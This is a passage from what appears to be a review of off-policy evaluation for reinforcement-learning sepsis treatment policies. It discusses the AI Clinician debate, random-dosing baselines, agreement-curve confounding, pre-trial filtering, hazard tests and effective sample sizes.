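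Learning algorithms can produce policies of this kind without anyone intending it. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients get aggressive treatment and many of them die, so the records link aggressive treatment with death and contain almost no examples of minimal treatment. The algorithm then recommends minimal treatment, even though doctors rarely tried it. The estimator lacks the same data, so it won't reveal the mistake.

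Gottesman and colleagues also compared estimators on the same policies. With the weighted doubly robust estimator, only the learned policy had a range of values that was fairly narrow and above the clinicians' value. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no outcome model, the ranges were wider and the advantage disappeared. They suspect that the doubly robust estimate was too high because it relied on an overly optimistic outcome model, which had implied a mortality of zero. Nanayakkara and colleagues, who also learned a sepsis policy, chose not to use off-policy evaluation and did not claim that their policy was better than doctors.

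### Rebuilding the AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues asked the AI Clinician's developers for their code in October 2018. While they waited, they rebuilt the method from its published description, using 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, about 40% of whom died. They used one-hour time steps because vasopressors act almost immediately.

The rebuilt policy also beat the clinicians: its best version had a value of about 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors. Jeter and colleagues convert the policy's value into a mortality of roughly 30%. They then plotted its advice for one patient beside the doctors' doses. Between hours 20 and 35, the policy advised no treatment, although the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of that time.

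Jeter and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the evaluation gives little weight to patients who died despite intensive treatment if the policy would have treated them differently, so the policy is not penalized for avoiding treatment in difficult cases. Second, the only reward is for survival or death at the end, so the algorithm gets no direct signal that a vasopressor raises blood pressure.

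Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reply that a single "cherry-picked" patient from a different model and a different group of patients can't show how the AI Clinician behaves. They also find the patient odd, because the doctors tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little increase in vasopressor, which suggests they had a reason that isn't recorded in the data. They note that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term have sometimes worsened survival in trials, so they based the reward on the outcome that matters to patients.

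The reply is fair with respect to the AI Clinician. But the rebuilt policy still shows that a policy can be estimated to reduce mortality by ten percentage points while giving advice that most intensive care doctors would reject.

Komorowski and colleagues also respond to the point about the zero-drug policy. When weighted importance sampling evaluates that policy, it discards every patient who received a drug, so the estimated value describes only the healthiest patients. They argue that the AI Clinician didn't benefit from this bias, because it gives vasopressors more often than doctors do. If the bias had driven the result, the AI Clinician would mostly have recommended no treatment. They had also restricted it to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 patient states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time.

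This rules out the simplest version of the problem. But the estimator scores each policy on the patients whose doctors agreed with it, and those patients may be unusual in other ways. In Gottesman and colleagues' test data, the 25 of 3,855 patients whose doctors followed the learned policy throughout stayed 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Komorowski and colleagues say that little can be inferred when the learned policy and the clinicians' policy differ, regardless of which was wrong, and that nothing indicates a bias towards the least sick. That would be reassuring if the discarded patients resembled the others, but in the example above the discarded patients were the sickest fifth.

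Jeter and colleagues also objected to the second database, eRI. They calculated that 83.5% of its patients had sepsis, which is implausibly high, and took this as a sign of biased selection. Komorowski and colleagues showed that the calculation left out about 900,000 patients who had no sign of infection. Including them lowers the rate to about 10%, so this objection fails.

### Random dosing against the doctors

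The AI Clinician's score is easier to judge if we know what a bad policy scores on the same scale. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran this check systematically on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with the usual four-hour steps and 25 treatments. Of the ten policies they evaluated, four came from reinforcement learning algorithms, one was a neural network trained to imitate the doctors, and five ignored the patient's condition. These five include never treating, always giving the highest dose of both drugs, and picking at random from the 25 treatments.

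They combined the ten policies with nine metrics, 13 groups of patients and three rewards, and repeated everything with five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. The first reward is ±100 for survival or death. The second adds changes in the SOFA score and lactate, and the third uses the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), a hospital score based mainly on vital signs. These are the values by weighted importance sampling for the whole test set:

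| Reward | Clinicians | Never treat | Random | Imitation of doctors | Best learned policy | Worst learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival or death | 61.5 | 84.3 | 86.8 | 86.7 | 89.4 | 84.3 |
| SOFA and lactate | 9.5 | 13.3 | 16.3 | 15.5 | 13.8 | 10.2 |
| NEWS2 | −4.39 | −4.58 | −3.84 | −4.22 | −3.79 | −5.83 |

Random treatment scored higher than the clinicians under all three rewards. Under the SOFA reward, it also scored higher than all four learned policies. The imitation network, which should score about the same as the clinicians it copies, scored 25 points higher than they did on the first reward.

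In Luo and colleagues' data, a policy that chooses treatments at random had an advantage of 25 points over clinicians. The best learned policy scored less than three points higher than that, which is about as much as its score varied from one random seed to another. The AI Clinician's advantage over clinicians was about 28 points, on a different database but with the same ±100 reward and discount factor.

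The value for never treating, 84.29, looks suspicious because it is exactly the discounted reward of a patient who survives after 18 time steps (100 × 0.99¹⁷). Two of the learned policies have the same value to the second decimal. Luo and colleagues don't discuss this, but the most likely explanation is that one patient, or a few with records of the same length, received almost all of the weight.

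Luo and colleagues' doubly robust estimates are strange in a different way. On the ±100 reward, all ten policies have values between −0.35 and −0.95, which would mean about half the patients die under any of them. The imitation network has a value of −0.54, although the doctors it imitates have a value of 61.5. Always giving the highest dose ranks second, although its weighted importance sampling estimate is −89. Luo and colleagues attribute these results to errors in both models that the estimator combines. Results this far off could also come from a fault in their implementation, so they are weak evidence about doubly robust estimators in general.

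The importance sampling results are harder to dismiss. Luo and colleagues found that their model of the doctors' choices made its largest errors where it predicted the smallest probabilities, which produce the largest weights. They then tried to improve the model with temperature scaling, a standard calibration method. This made the largest weights larger, and under each reward at least one policy that ignored the patient still beat the clinicians.

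The ranking of the algorithms also changed with the reward. A plain deep Q-network came first most often with NEWS2, while conservative Q-learning, which penalizes treatments that are rare in the records, came first most often with the survival reward. With the SOFA reward, each of the four algorithms came first less often than the imitation network. A researcher who tries one algorithm with one reward and one estimator can therefore get a favourable result that another reasonable choice would reverse.

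Luo and colleagues don't dismiss reinforcement learning for sepsis. Among patients whose NEWS2 score was improving quickly but erratically, conservative Q-learning beat the imitation network on nearly every metric, including how closely its choices matched the doctors'. They want researchers to report simple baselines routinely, because these can reveal a faulty evaluation method, such as one that ranks random dosing above intensive care doctors.

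### Why deaths rise with distance from almost any rule

Agreement analysis needs no weights, but it can mislead because very ill patients tend to get unusual doses. It is part of the evidence for the AI Clinician and for later policies such as the one in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where mortality was mostly lower when the doctors' doses were close to the model's. Those patients may have been less ill to begin with.

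Suppose the dose of fluid makes no difference to survival. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are moderately ill and 200 are very ill. 10% of the moderately ill die, as do 40% of the very ill. Doctors give most of the moderately ill a medium dose. They give many of the very ill far more because their blood pressure has collapsed, and others almost none because their lungs are already full of fluid. The rule being evaluated gives everyone a medium dose.

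| Recorded dose | Moderately ill | Very ill | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the rule | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25% |
| Close to the rule | 700 | 50 | 90 | 12% |
| Far above the rule | 50 | 100 | 45 | 30% |

Mortality is 12% for patients whose doses were close to the rule and 28% for the rest, yet giving everyone the medium dose would save nobody. Plotted on a graph, this pattern is the U-shaped curve that researchers present as support for their policies.

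Adjusting for severity removes the pattern only if the records capture severity fully. Suppose half of the very ill patients, spread evenly over the three rows, are recorded as moderately ill. Mortality among the 900 patients recorded as moderately ill is then 20% for those treated far below the rule, 11% for those treated close to it and 25% for those treated far above it. The adjusted analysis still appears to support the rule, even though the rule has no effect.

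Gottesman and colleagues used data from real patients to draw the curves for their learned policy and for two bad ones, random treatment and no treatment. All three gave the same U shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. This was partly because of how the doses were grouped into levels. Doctors usually give small doses and occasionally very large ones, so the typical dose in every level but the top one is close to zero on the scale of the graph. Most recommendations then look like "give nothing", and the graph mainly shows that patients on high doses die more often.

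Komorowski and colleagues concede another flaw. Their graph used each patient's average gap between the recorded and the recommended dose, so a patient who got a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. They published a new version based on the total absolute gap, which fixes the averaging problem but still does not account for how sick the patients were.

Jeter and colleagues report that patients in MIMIC-III who got up to 1.2 litres less fluid than the AI Clinician advised died nearly twice as often, while a similar shortfall in eRI had no effect. That fits poorly with Komorowski and colleagues' description of mortality rising whether patients got more or less than advised. They reply that the MIMIC-III test set was small and its curve noisy, and that nobody knows whether giving less fluid does harm. The second point is right, but it also means that the fluid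 curve can't confirm the policy's advice.

Researchers still use agreement analysis, in a more careful form. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, trained policies with different rewards on 25,370 stays from MIMIC-IV. For each policy, they measured how far the doctors' choices were from its advice, adjusting for age, other illnesses and several measures of initial severity. The odds of death were about 60% higher for each standard deviation of distance, whether the policy came from their new reward or from two of the older ones. For a random policy, the associations were weak or inconsistent.

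That last result counts against a simple reading of Gottesman and colleagues, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. On a scale of five dose levels, a random recommendation is on average two levels away from both a patient on no drug and a patient on the highest dose. The least ill and the most ill patients are therefore equally far from the random policy, and their low and high mortality rates tend to offset each other. A rule that gives everyone the same low dose would have been a harder test. Tan and colleagues describe their results as associations, not proof that a policy is better.

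### Two rules for vasopressin

The agreement analysis in OVISS found lower odds of death when doctors' decisions matched the learned rule, which starts vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) reported a similar result for a different rule, one hospital's protocol of starting vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 and withholding it at lower doses. Among 155 patients, in-hospital mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they didn't. After adjustment for severity, the odds ratio for death when doctors departed from the protocol was 2.27, with a wide interval (1.08 to 4.85).

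The two rules conflict for many patients, since at least half of the learned rule's starts come at doses where the protocol calls for waiting. Following either rule was associated with lower mortality. Lower mortality among patients whose doctors followed a rule therefore seems to be poor evidence for that particular rule, though this is only an inference from two studies that were not designed to be compared.

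The learned rule partly agrees with the protocol. The percentages that de Nadal reports imply that in 38 of the 57 cases where doctors departed from the protocol, they withheld vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 or more. The learned rule would probably have advised the drug for most of these patients too.

Less ill patients can also end up in the group that followed the rule. Of the 98 patients whose treatment matched the protocol, 35 received vasopressin, and the other 63 matched it because they never needed enough norepinephrine to reach the threshold. De Nadal warns that such differences may remain after adjustment. This bias is weaker in OVISS, where the rule advises vasopressin for nearly everyone, so leaving a patient on norepinephrine alone usually counts as disagreement.

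### Faults in a study and faults in a method

Some of these objections each apply to only one study. The patient Jeter and colleagues describe is evidence only about their rebuilt model, and the doubly robust values near zero are evidence only about Luo and colleagues' implementation. Luo and colleagues also restricted every algorithm to a single linear layer, which may have made the learned policies worse than they could be, but that doesn't explain why random dosing scored higher than the doctors.

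A larger database or a better learning algorithm would not remove the never-treat problem or the U-shaped curve, because both come from the methods. Limiting a policy to common treatments, as the AI Clinician's developers did, reduces the never-treat problem. Gottesman and colleagues recommend going further by evaluating only policies that stay close to what doctors do, inspecting the weights every time, and asking clinicians whether the advice makes sense. They advise against using U-shaped curves at all. But they think it would be unethical to ignore the records, and they compare learning from them to learning from colleagues.

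The defenders' broadest reply is that they never made the claim critics attack. Komorowski and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that is far from ready for use on patients. This addresses the worry that hospitals might use it too soon, but not whether the estimates show that the policy is better than clinicians. It is also more modest than the title of their original paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*.

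## The case for off-policy evaluation as a filter before trials

Off-policy evaluation may help researchers choose which policy to test, even if it cannot show whether that policy is better than doctors. People who hold this view accept most of the criticism of the published comparisons. They would use off-policy evaluation to discard bad policies and rank the rest, then test for superiority in studies that follow new patients.

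Researchers can learn a hundred policies from the same records but can test only one or two on patients, so they need some way to choose which to test. A two-arm trial needs more than 5,000 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 20% to 17% with the usual error rates.

Even a fairly crude filter would help. Suppose 10 of 100 learned policies are truly better than usual care, and a filter passes 80% of those and 20% of the other 90. Then 8 better policies and 18 others pass, so a policy picked at random from those 26 has a 31% chance of being better than usual care, compared with 10% for one picked at random from all 100.

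Ranking policies also requires less accuracy from an estimator than comparing them with doctors does. An estimator that overstates every policy's value by 25 points still ranks the policies correctly. The ranking can be wrong if the overstatement is larger for bad policies than for good ones.

### Choosing among 96 policies

Tang and Wiens tested the idea on their sepsis simulator, where they could calculate every policy's true value. In each of ten runs, they simulated 10,000 patients for learning and another 10,000 for validation. They learned 96 policies from the first set, varying the size of the neural network, the learning rate and the number of training rounds. They then scored every policy on the second set with each estimator and compared the scores with the true values.

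The rank correlation in the table is 1 if an estimator puts the policies in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. The last column gives the number of models a researcher has to fit, assuming fitted Q-evaluation runs for 20 rounds.

| Estimator | Rank correlation | Models to fit for 96 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 | 1,920 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | 1 |
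| Model-based | 0.66 | 2, plus a simulation for each policy |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.64 | 1,921 |
| The learning algorithm's own value estimates | below 0.3 | none |

Tang and Wiens also measured regret, the gap in true value between the best of the 96 policies and the one with the highest score. Regret was lowest for fitted Q-evaluation and weighted importance sampling. The doubly robust estimator sometimes picked a policy more than 0.5 worse than the best, on a scale from −1 (everyone dies) to 1 (everyone lives). Ignoring discounting, a difference of 0.5 is 25 percentage points of survival. But with every estimator, the five highest-scoring policies nearly always included one about as good as the best. This is probably the most encouraging result for the filter, because a research group can examine five policies closely even if it can take only one to a trial.

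The table also shows why researchers are tempted to use the less accurate methods. Weighted importance sampling needs a single model of the doctors' choices, however many policies there are, while fitted Q-evaluation starts again for each one. Tang and Wiens therefore propose two stages:

1. Score all 96 policies by weighted importance sampling and keep the top 24.
2. Rank those 24 by fitted Q-evaluation and take the best.

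This procedure matched or beat running fitted Q-evaluation on all 96 policies, with roughly a quarter of the computation. It did worse with only 500 validation patients, presumably because the noisy first stage discarded good policies, but not with 1,000 or more.

### Simulated patients and real ones

In their main experiment, Tang and Wiens simulated doctors who chose treatments at random. When they instead simulated doctors who chose nearly optimally and picked at random one time in ten, regret rose only slightly. Even these doctors gave every kind of patient each of the eight possible treatments at least 1% of the time, which real doctors don't do.

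The simulator also has no missing measurements, no measurement errors and no reasons for treatment outside the recorded state. Tang and Wiens acknowledge most of these limits. Their experiment is good evidence of how chance affects the estimators' accuracy, but it can't show how doctors' unrecorded reasons for treatment affect it. Some of the 96 policies were also trained for only one or two rounds, so they were presumably poor and easy to rank at the bottom. A researcher with real data mostly has to choose among policies that all look reasonable.

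Luo and colleagues' results on real records are less encouraging, because weighted importance sampling scored random dosing above some of the learned policies. As the first stage, that estimator might well have kept random dosing and rejected a learned policy. Its error also varies by policy, favouring those that withhold treatment from the sickest patients. The second stage might catch such a policy, but nobody can check this on real records because the policies' true values are unknown.

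For this reason, most supporters of the filter want people to look at what lies behind the score.

### Records that carry the estimate

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, proposed showing clinicians the few records on which an estimate depends. They define the influence of a recorded time step $j$ as the relative change in the estimated value when the researcher leaves that step out:

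$$\tilde I_j = \frac{|\hat v_{-j} - \hat v|}{|\hat v|}$$

For importance sampling, the researcher leaves out a whole patient. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the policy of treating everyone had an estimated value of 0.75. Leaving out one of the nine treated mild patients who survived, with the other weights unchanged, lowers the estimate to 70/99, or 0.71, a change of 5.7%. Leaving out a treated severe patient who survived changes it by less than 1%. At the 5% threshold that Gottesman and colleagues use, a clinician would review nine of the 100 records.

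If no record's influence on the estimate exceeds the threshold, the estimate is at least stable in this respect. If some do, a clinician judges whether those records show a typical course of illness. If an influential step leads to a state in which no similar patient got the treatment the policy would give next, the researcher can conclude without asking a clinician that the records can't be used to evaluate the policy.

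The method was first tested on a simulator of tumour growth. The estimate was within 1% of the true value when the method flagged nothing, but off by 38% when it found this kind of dead end.

The researchers then applied the method to patients with dangerously low blood pressure in MIMIC-III, using 6,863 time steps from 346 patients. The policy recommended whatever doctors most often did for the 50 most similar patients. The method flagged six time steps, one of which had an influence of 29%. In that step, a patient's blood pressure seemed to collapse, yet the doctors gave no treatment. The intensive care doctor who reviewed it saw that the patient was alert and producing normal amounts of urine, and concluded that the reading was a measurement error or a harmless dip. Another flagged step had a wrong time stamp, which made the treatment appear to start too late. Each step stopped being influential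 after the researchers corrected its error.

A single bad reading among thousands had moved the estimate by almost a third, and a confidence interval would not have shown why. The method is much worse at detecting a bias that affects thousands of patients. If doctors generally give a drug for a reason missing from the records, no single patient has much influence on the estimate, so the method finds nothing unusual to flag.

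### Nineteen situations instead of thousands

Another option is to make the whole policy small enough to read. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues searched 15,653 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III for situations in which doctors had treated similar patients differently. They reduced 102,844 time points to 19 of these "decision regions". The learned policy recommends no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor or both only in these regions, and otherwise follows usual practice.

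Doctors had given each of the options fairly often, which also helps the estimate. The effective sample size was between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice, while earlier studies of low blood pressure reached at most a few hundred. The researchers learned one policy for each of three rewards, and all three scored higher than current practice by weighted importance sampling (between −0.48 and −0.30, against −0.67).

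Zhang and colleagues treat these scores as a reason to inspect the policies, and they found both sensible and doubtful advice. In one region, patients had only slightly low blood pressure and reassuring other measurements. Doctors still tended to give a vasopressor, while two of the three policies advised no treatment, which the researchers found reasonable. Two policies also advised no treatment in the two regions with the lowest blood pressure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the algorithm estimated little benefit from any treatment in patients who were likely to die regardless.

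Gottesman's 2018 study had found the same pattern in its learned policies. Here all three policies had passed the numerical test, but a reader could spot the problem in a chart with 19 entries. It would be much harder to spot in a policy with 750 states, and harder still in a neural network. The drawback of a readable policy is that it leaves out doses, which are most of what the AI Clinician recommends.

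### Four hazards

The AI Clinician's developers chose a test with a pass mark of sorts. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four decisions that are likely to harm a patient and counted how often doctors and the policy made them in MIMIC-III. The figures for doctors are their share of the occasions on which the situation arose:

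| Hazardous decision | Situation | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Very low blood pressure | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | High blood pressure | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Very low blood pressure and signs of too little blood volume | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid dose | Normal blood pressure, more than 10 litres of fluid already retained | 37.4% |

Across all 984,269 data points, the AI Clinician chose these hazardous decisions about 6% less often than doctors did. The developers then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each one, and the new version chose them 12% less often than doctors.

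The policy made these decisions at 1.9% of data points, compared with 2.2% for doctors. That 12% reduction is small, given that its developers had penalized it for exactly these decisions. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because doctors who left very low blood pressure untreated mostly did so in patients whose other measurements were good, and may have tolerated it on purpose. Festor and colleagues also suspect that some of the untreated patients were at the end of life, despite their efforts to exclude them. The test can work as a filter without the comparison. Researchers could reject any policy that gives the maximum vasopressor dose to patients with high blood pressure, whatever doctors do, unless there is a recorded reason for it.

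The off-policy estimates in the same study are a good argument for having such a test. The estimated value was 0 for the clinicians, 99.5 for the original policy and 90 for the retrained one. With the AI Clinician's original reward of ±100, a value of 0 would mean that about half the patients died, but roughly four out of five survived. For the original policy, the middle half of the bootstrap estimates runs from 99.5 to 99.5, which suggests that very few patients accounted for nearly all of the weight.

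### Asking doctors to dose the same patients

Another check is to compare a policy's doses with those experienced doctors would give from the same record, which Li and colleagues call "shadow mode". They showed three consultants from Imperial College's hospitals the records of ten MIMIC-III patients and asked for a dose of each drug and a measure of their certainty. They then calculated how many of the consultants would accept a given dose, allowing for each consultant's own uncertainty.

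For fluid, the average share was 58% for the doses patients actually received, 62% for the AI Clinician's doses and 64% for those of Li and colleagues' own policy. For vasopressors, the shares were 70%, 47% and 64%. About 23% of the AI Clinician's vasopressor doses were outside all three consultants' ranges, compared with 3% for both the real doses and Li and colleagues' policy. This fits the AI Clinician's tendency to recommend more vasopressor than doctors give. But all three consultants also found 13% of the real fluid doses unacceptable, perhaps because the doctors at the bedside knew something that wasn't in the records. The study had only three consultants and ten patients, and Li and colleagues call it a pilot.

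They also point out that, in any test of this kind, a policy's advice has to be close enough to doctors' choices to seem safe but different enough to improve on them. A policy that agreed with the consultants on every dose would pass easily but could not improve on their treatment.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe both drugs for 16 patients each. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with an explanation of which measurements had mattered most.

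Doctors who saw the AI Clinician's advice prescribed doses that differed from those of doctors without advice by an average of 90 millilitres per hour for fluids and 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute for vasopressors. Adding an explanation made no real difference (85 and 0.05). Seeing other doctors' doses changed prescriptions a little less (70 and 0.04), and that effect was not statistically significant. How useful doctors found the explanations was unrelated to how closely they followed the advice, so researchers shouldn't rely on questionnaires to find out whether explanations work.

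Doctors' prescriptions also became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than their usual one, and more varied when it was higher. The AI Clinician recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors usually give, so it might make fluid doses more uniform and vasopressor doses more varied.

Later experiments resembled a ward more closely. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a physical simulation, doctors changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestions, some of which were deliberately unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a similar set-up, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Doctors in its pilot agreed with 93% of the investigators' safety ratings of the suggestions.

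Off-policy evaluation, used as a filter before trials, estimates what would happen if every dose followed the policy. In a hospital, doctors would follow some of the advice, ignore some and adjust the rest, and the records contain no information on how well that mixture would work.

### Silent runs on current patients

Before showing a policy's advice to clinicians, researchers can run the policy on current patients' data and hide the results from the doctors treating them. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, an official British summary of the AI Clinician's first hospital evaluation, describes a plan to do this in two hospital groups and then show the advice to clinicians. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the follow-up study's registration, investigators in the first study showed batches of patient data to off-duty clinicians. The follow-up runs the policy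 in real time on bedside computers in four London intensive care units. Decentrialz's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists the first study's status as unknown.

Two newer protocols take similar steps for patients on ventilators. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* tests whether a system for setting ventilators gives stable and plausible advice on live data in four European units. The investigators use agreement with clinicians as a reference point and say that agreement is not evidence of benefit to patients. Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, plan to ask 350 clinicians whether treatment plans for patients with sepsis and severe lung failure came from a computer or from doctors. If the clinicians can't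 tell, the investigators would count that as a sign of safety. This seems a fair test for gross errors, but as with Li and colleagues' consultants, a system that does better than doctors might fail it.

A silent run, in which doctors treat patients without seeing the policy's advice, can expose problems that are hard to see in old records, such as a laboratory result that arrives too late to be useful. Researchers also fix the policy before the data exist, so they can't tune it to those data. But because the advice doesn't affect treatment, they would still need off-policy evaluation, with the same assumptions, to learn whether the policy would have saved more patients.

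### Good policies discarded and bad ones passed

A filter that relies on the records will tend to discard policies that depart from common practice, because the estimates for those policies are the least certain. Expert inspection also tends to discard them. Some of the doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment objected that the measurements in the explanations made no physiological sense. They may have been right, but doctors would have raised the same objection to an algorithm that had found a real pattern unknown to them.

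A policy can also pass the filter for the wrong reasons. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a policy that achieved the best survival possible in a simulator built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. Tests of which inputs affected its choices showed that it relied mostly on the doses a patient had already received and much less on the patient's changing condition. A ranking by estimated survival would have put this policy first, even though the policy could easily fail in a hospital where doctors dose differently.

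The most direct test of the filter so far found both kinds of error in one system. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used a model that recommends whichever of 12 treatments had the lowest mortality among similar patients. On 6,928 MIMIC-IV patients held out from training, weighted importance sampling estimated the model's value to be 2.97 higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61), so the usual filter would have passed it.

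The advantage disappeared in complex patients, those with abnormal results in many organ systems. For them, the model's estimated value was 2.98 below the clinicians', although the interval was wide (−6.24 to 1.38). Sivaraman and colleagues then chose six complex patients and asked five experts to rate every possible treatment. They also asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat the same patients, with and without advice. For these patients, unaided physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, while always following the model's single recommendation would have done so only 31.8% of the time.

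Physicians who saw that recommendation, however, chose a top-rated treatment 56.3% of the time. The gain over unaided physicians was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but the advice evidently did no harm. When it was poor, physicians often chose a neighbouring treatment on the grid, and a few wrote that it had made them think harder about the patient. A strict filter would have rejected this model for its advice on complex patients, even though physicians may do slightly better with it. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid, instead of one recommendation, chose a top-rated treatment only 42.9% of the time.

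### What supporters want researchers to report

In 2019 Gottesman and others published guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare, which Li and colleagues followed in designing their test. Researchers following the guidelines check whether the algorithm had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the estimate effectively rests on, and whether the policy would behave as intended on future patients.

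Later work makes more specific requests. Tang and Wiens want every study to report how it chose its final policy. Most health care studies fix their algorithm's settings in advance, so one algorithm may beat another because its settings happened to suit the data. Reporting the selection process would also show how many policies the researchers tried, and so how much chance may have inflated the winner's score. Festor and colleagues want developers to record the hazards, the limits they set and the test results throughout development, so that regulators can check them. Sivaraman and colleagues want results for complex patients as well as the average, and experiments on how an algorithm's advice changes doctors' decisions.

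## How much of the record bears on the new policy

The number of patients behind an estimate is the easiest to calculate of the things supporters of the filter want researchers to report. It is also often where a claim of superiority looks weakest.

The AI Clinician and many of its successors cover up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, which makes 18 decisions. Suppose that at each decision doctors have a 50% chance of choosing the policy's treatment. The chance that a patient's whole stay matches the policy is then $0.5^{18}$, or about 4 in a million. Closer agreement helps a great deal:

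| Chance of a match at each step | Chance of a match at all 18 steps | Full matches among 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0004% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 180 |
| 90% | 15% | 1,500 |
| 95% | 40% | 4,000 |

On eRI, doctors gave a fluid dose close to the AI Clinician's recommendation only about 36% of the time, so the fluid and vasopressor doses can't both have been close more often than that. At 36% per step, the chance of a match at all 18 steps is about one in 100 million, and eRI had only 79,073 admissions.

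In real data, more patients match a policy throughout their stays than this, because many stays are shorter than 18 steps and agreement runs in streaks. A patient who needs no treatment now probably needs none four hours later. For the same reasons, the patients who match are not typical. The learned policy tested by Gottesman and colleagues matched 25 of 3,855 test patients throughout their stays. They also tried a policy that always gives the treatment doctors most often chose in that state, and no fixed policy can match the doctors much more closely. It matched 167 patients, whose stays averaged 6 steps, compared with 13 for all patients.

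Overlap can also fail completely. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) uses the term "positivity violation" for cases where a strategy calls for an action that clinicians never took in that situation. Collecting more records of the same kind helps if the action was rare, but not if it never happened.

### Softening, capping and the lone survivor

Researchers soften a policy so that patients whose doctors departed from it keep some weight. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) gives the learned treatment a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among all treatments in proportion to how often clinicians are estimated to choose them. At each step where the doctors chose a different treatment, the patient's weight is then multiplied by 0.1 instead of 0. Where they gave the learned treatment, and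 they choose it half the time, the weight is multiplied by 0.9/0.5 + 0.1, or 1.9.

The softened policy uses the doctors' policy for one decision in ten, so 85% of 18-step stays include at least one decision that the learned policy didn't make.

Capping the weights also changes what the estimate means. Sun and Tang cap a patient's total weight at $1.438^H$ for a stay of $H$ steps, which is about 690 for 18 steps. With the factors above, a patient whose doctors matched the policy at every step would have a weight of about 104,000, and one with a single mismatch about 5,500. The cap reduces both to 690, while a patient with two mismatches keeps a weight of 288. This limits how much one patient can affect the estimate, but it also counts some patients whose treatment departed from the policy as if it had matched at every step.

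In Sun and Tang's results, a policy's estimated value depends closely on its effective sample size. Their reward is 100 for a survivor and 0 for a death, and 5.9% of their patients died, so the clinicians' value is about 94. The candidate policies with the smallest effective sample sizes had estimated values close to 100, and the estimates fell as the effective sample size rose.

If nearly all the weight falls on one patient, the estimate is close to that patient's outcome, and 94 patients in 100 survived. A researcher who picks the policy with the highest estimate will often pick one whose estimate rests on one patient who survived. Sun and Tang guarded against this by setting a minimum effective sample size, though they chose the cut-offs by hand. The four-hour policy they selected with a nearest-neighbour model of the doctors had an estimated value of 94.9 (95% confidence interval 92.5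 to 96.7). The clinicians' value of 94.1 is well inside that interval.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, a 2022 study of a learning method designed to preserve overlap, also required a minimum, 200 patients. Its result is the best in this collection from sepsis studies:

| Policy | Effective sample size | Test patients | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, Gottesman and colleagues | at most 25 | 3,855 | 0.6% |
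| Doctors' most common treatment, Gottesman and colleagues | at most 167 | 3,855 | 4.3% |
| Learned policy, *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* | 437 | 2,995 | 14.6% |
| Four-hour policy, Sun and Tang | 162 | about 2,760 | 5.9% |
| Language-model policy, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies* | 1.9 | 500 | 0.4% |
| Imitation of doctors, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies* | 2.5 | 500 | 0.5% |

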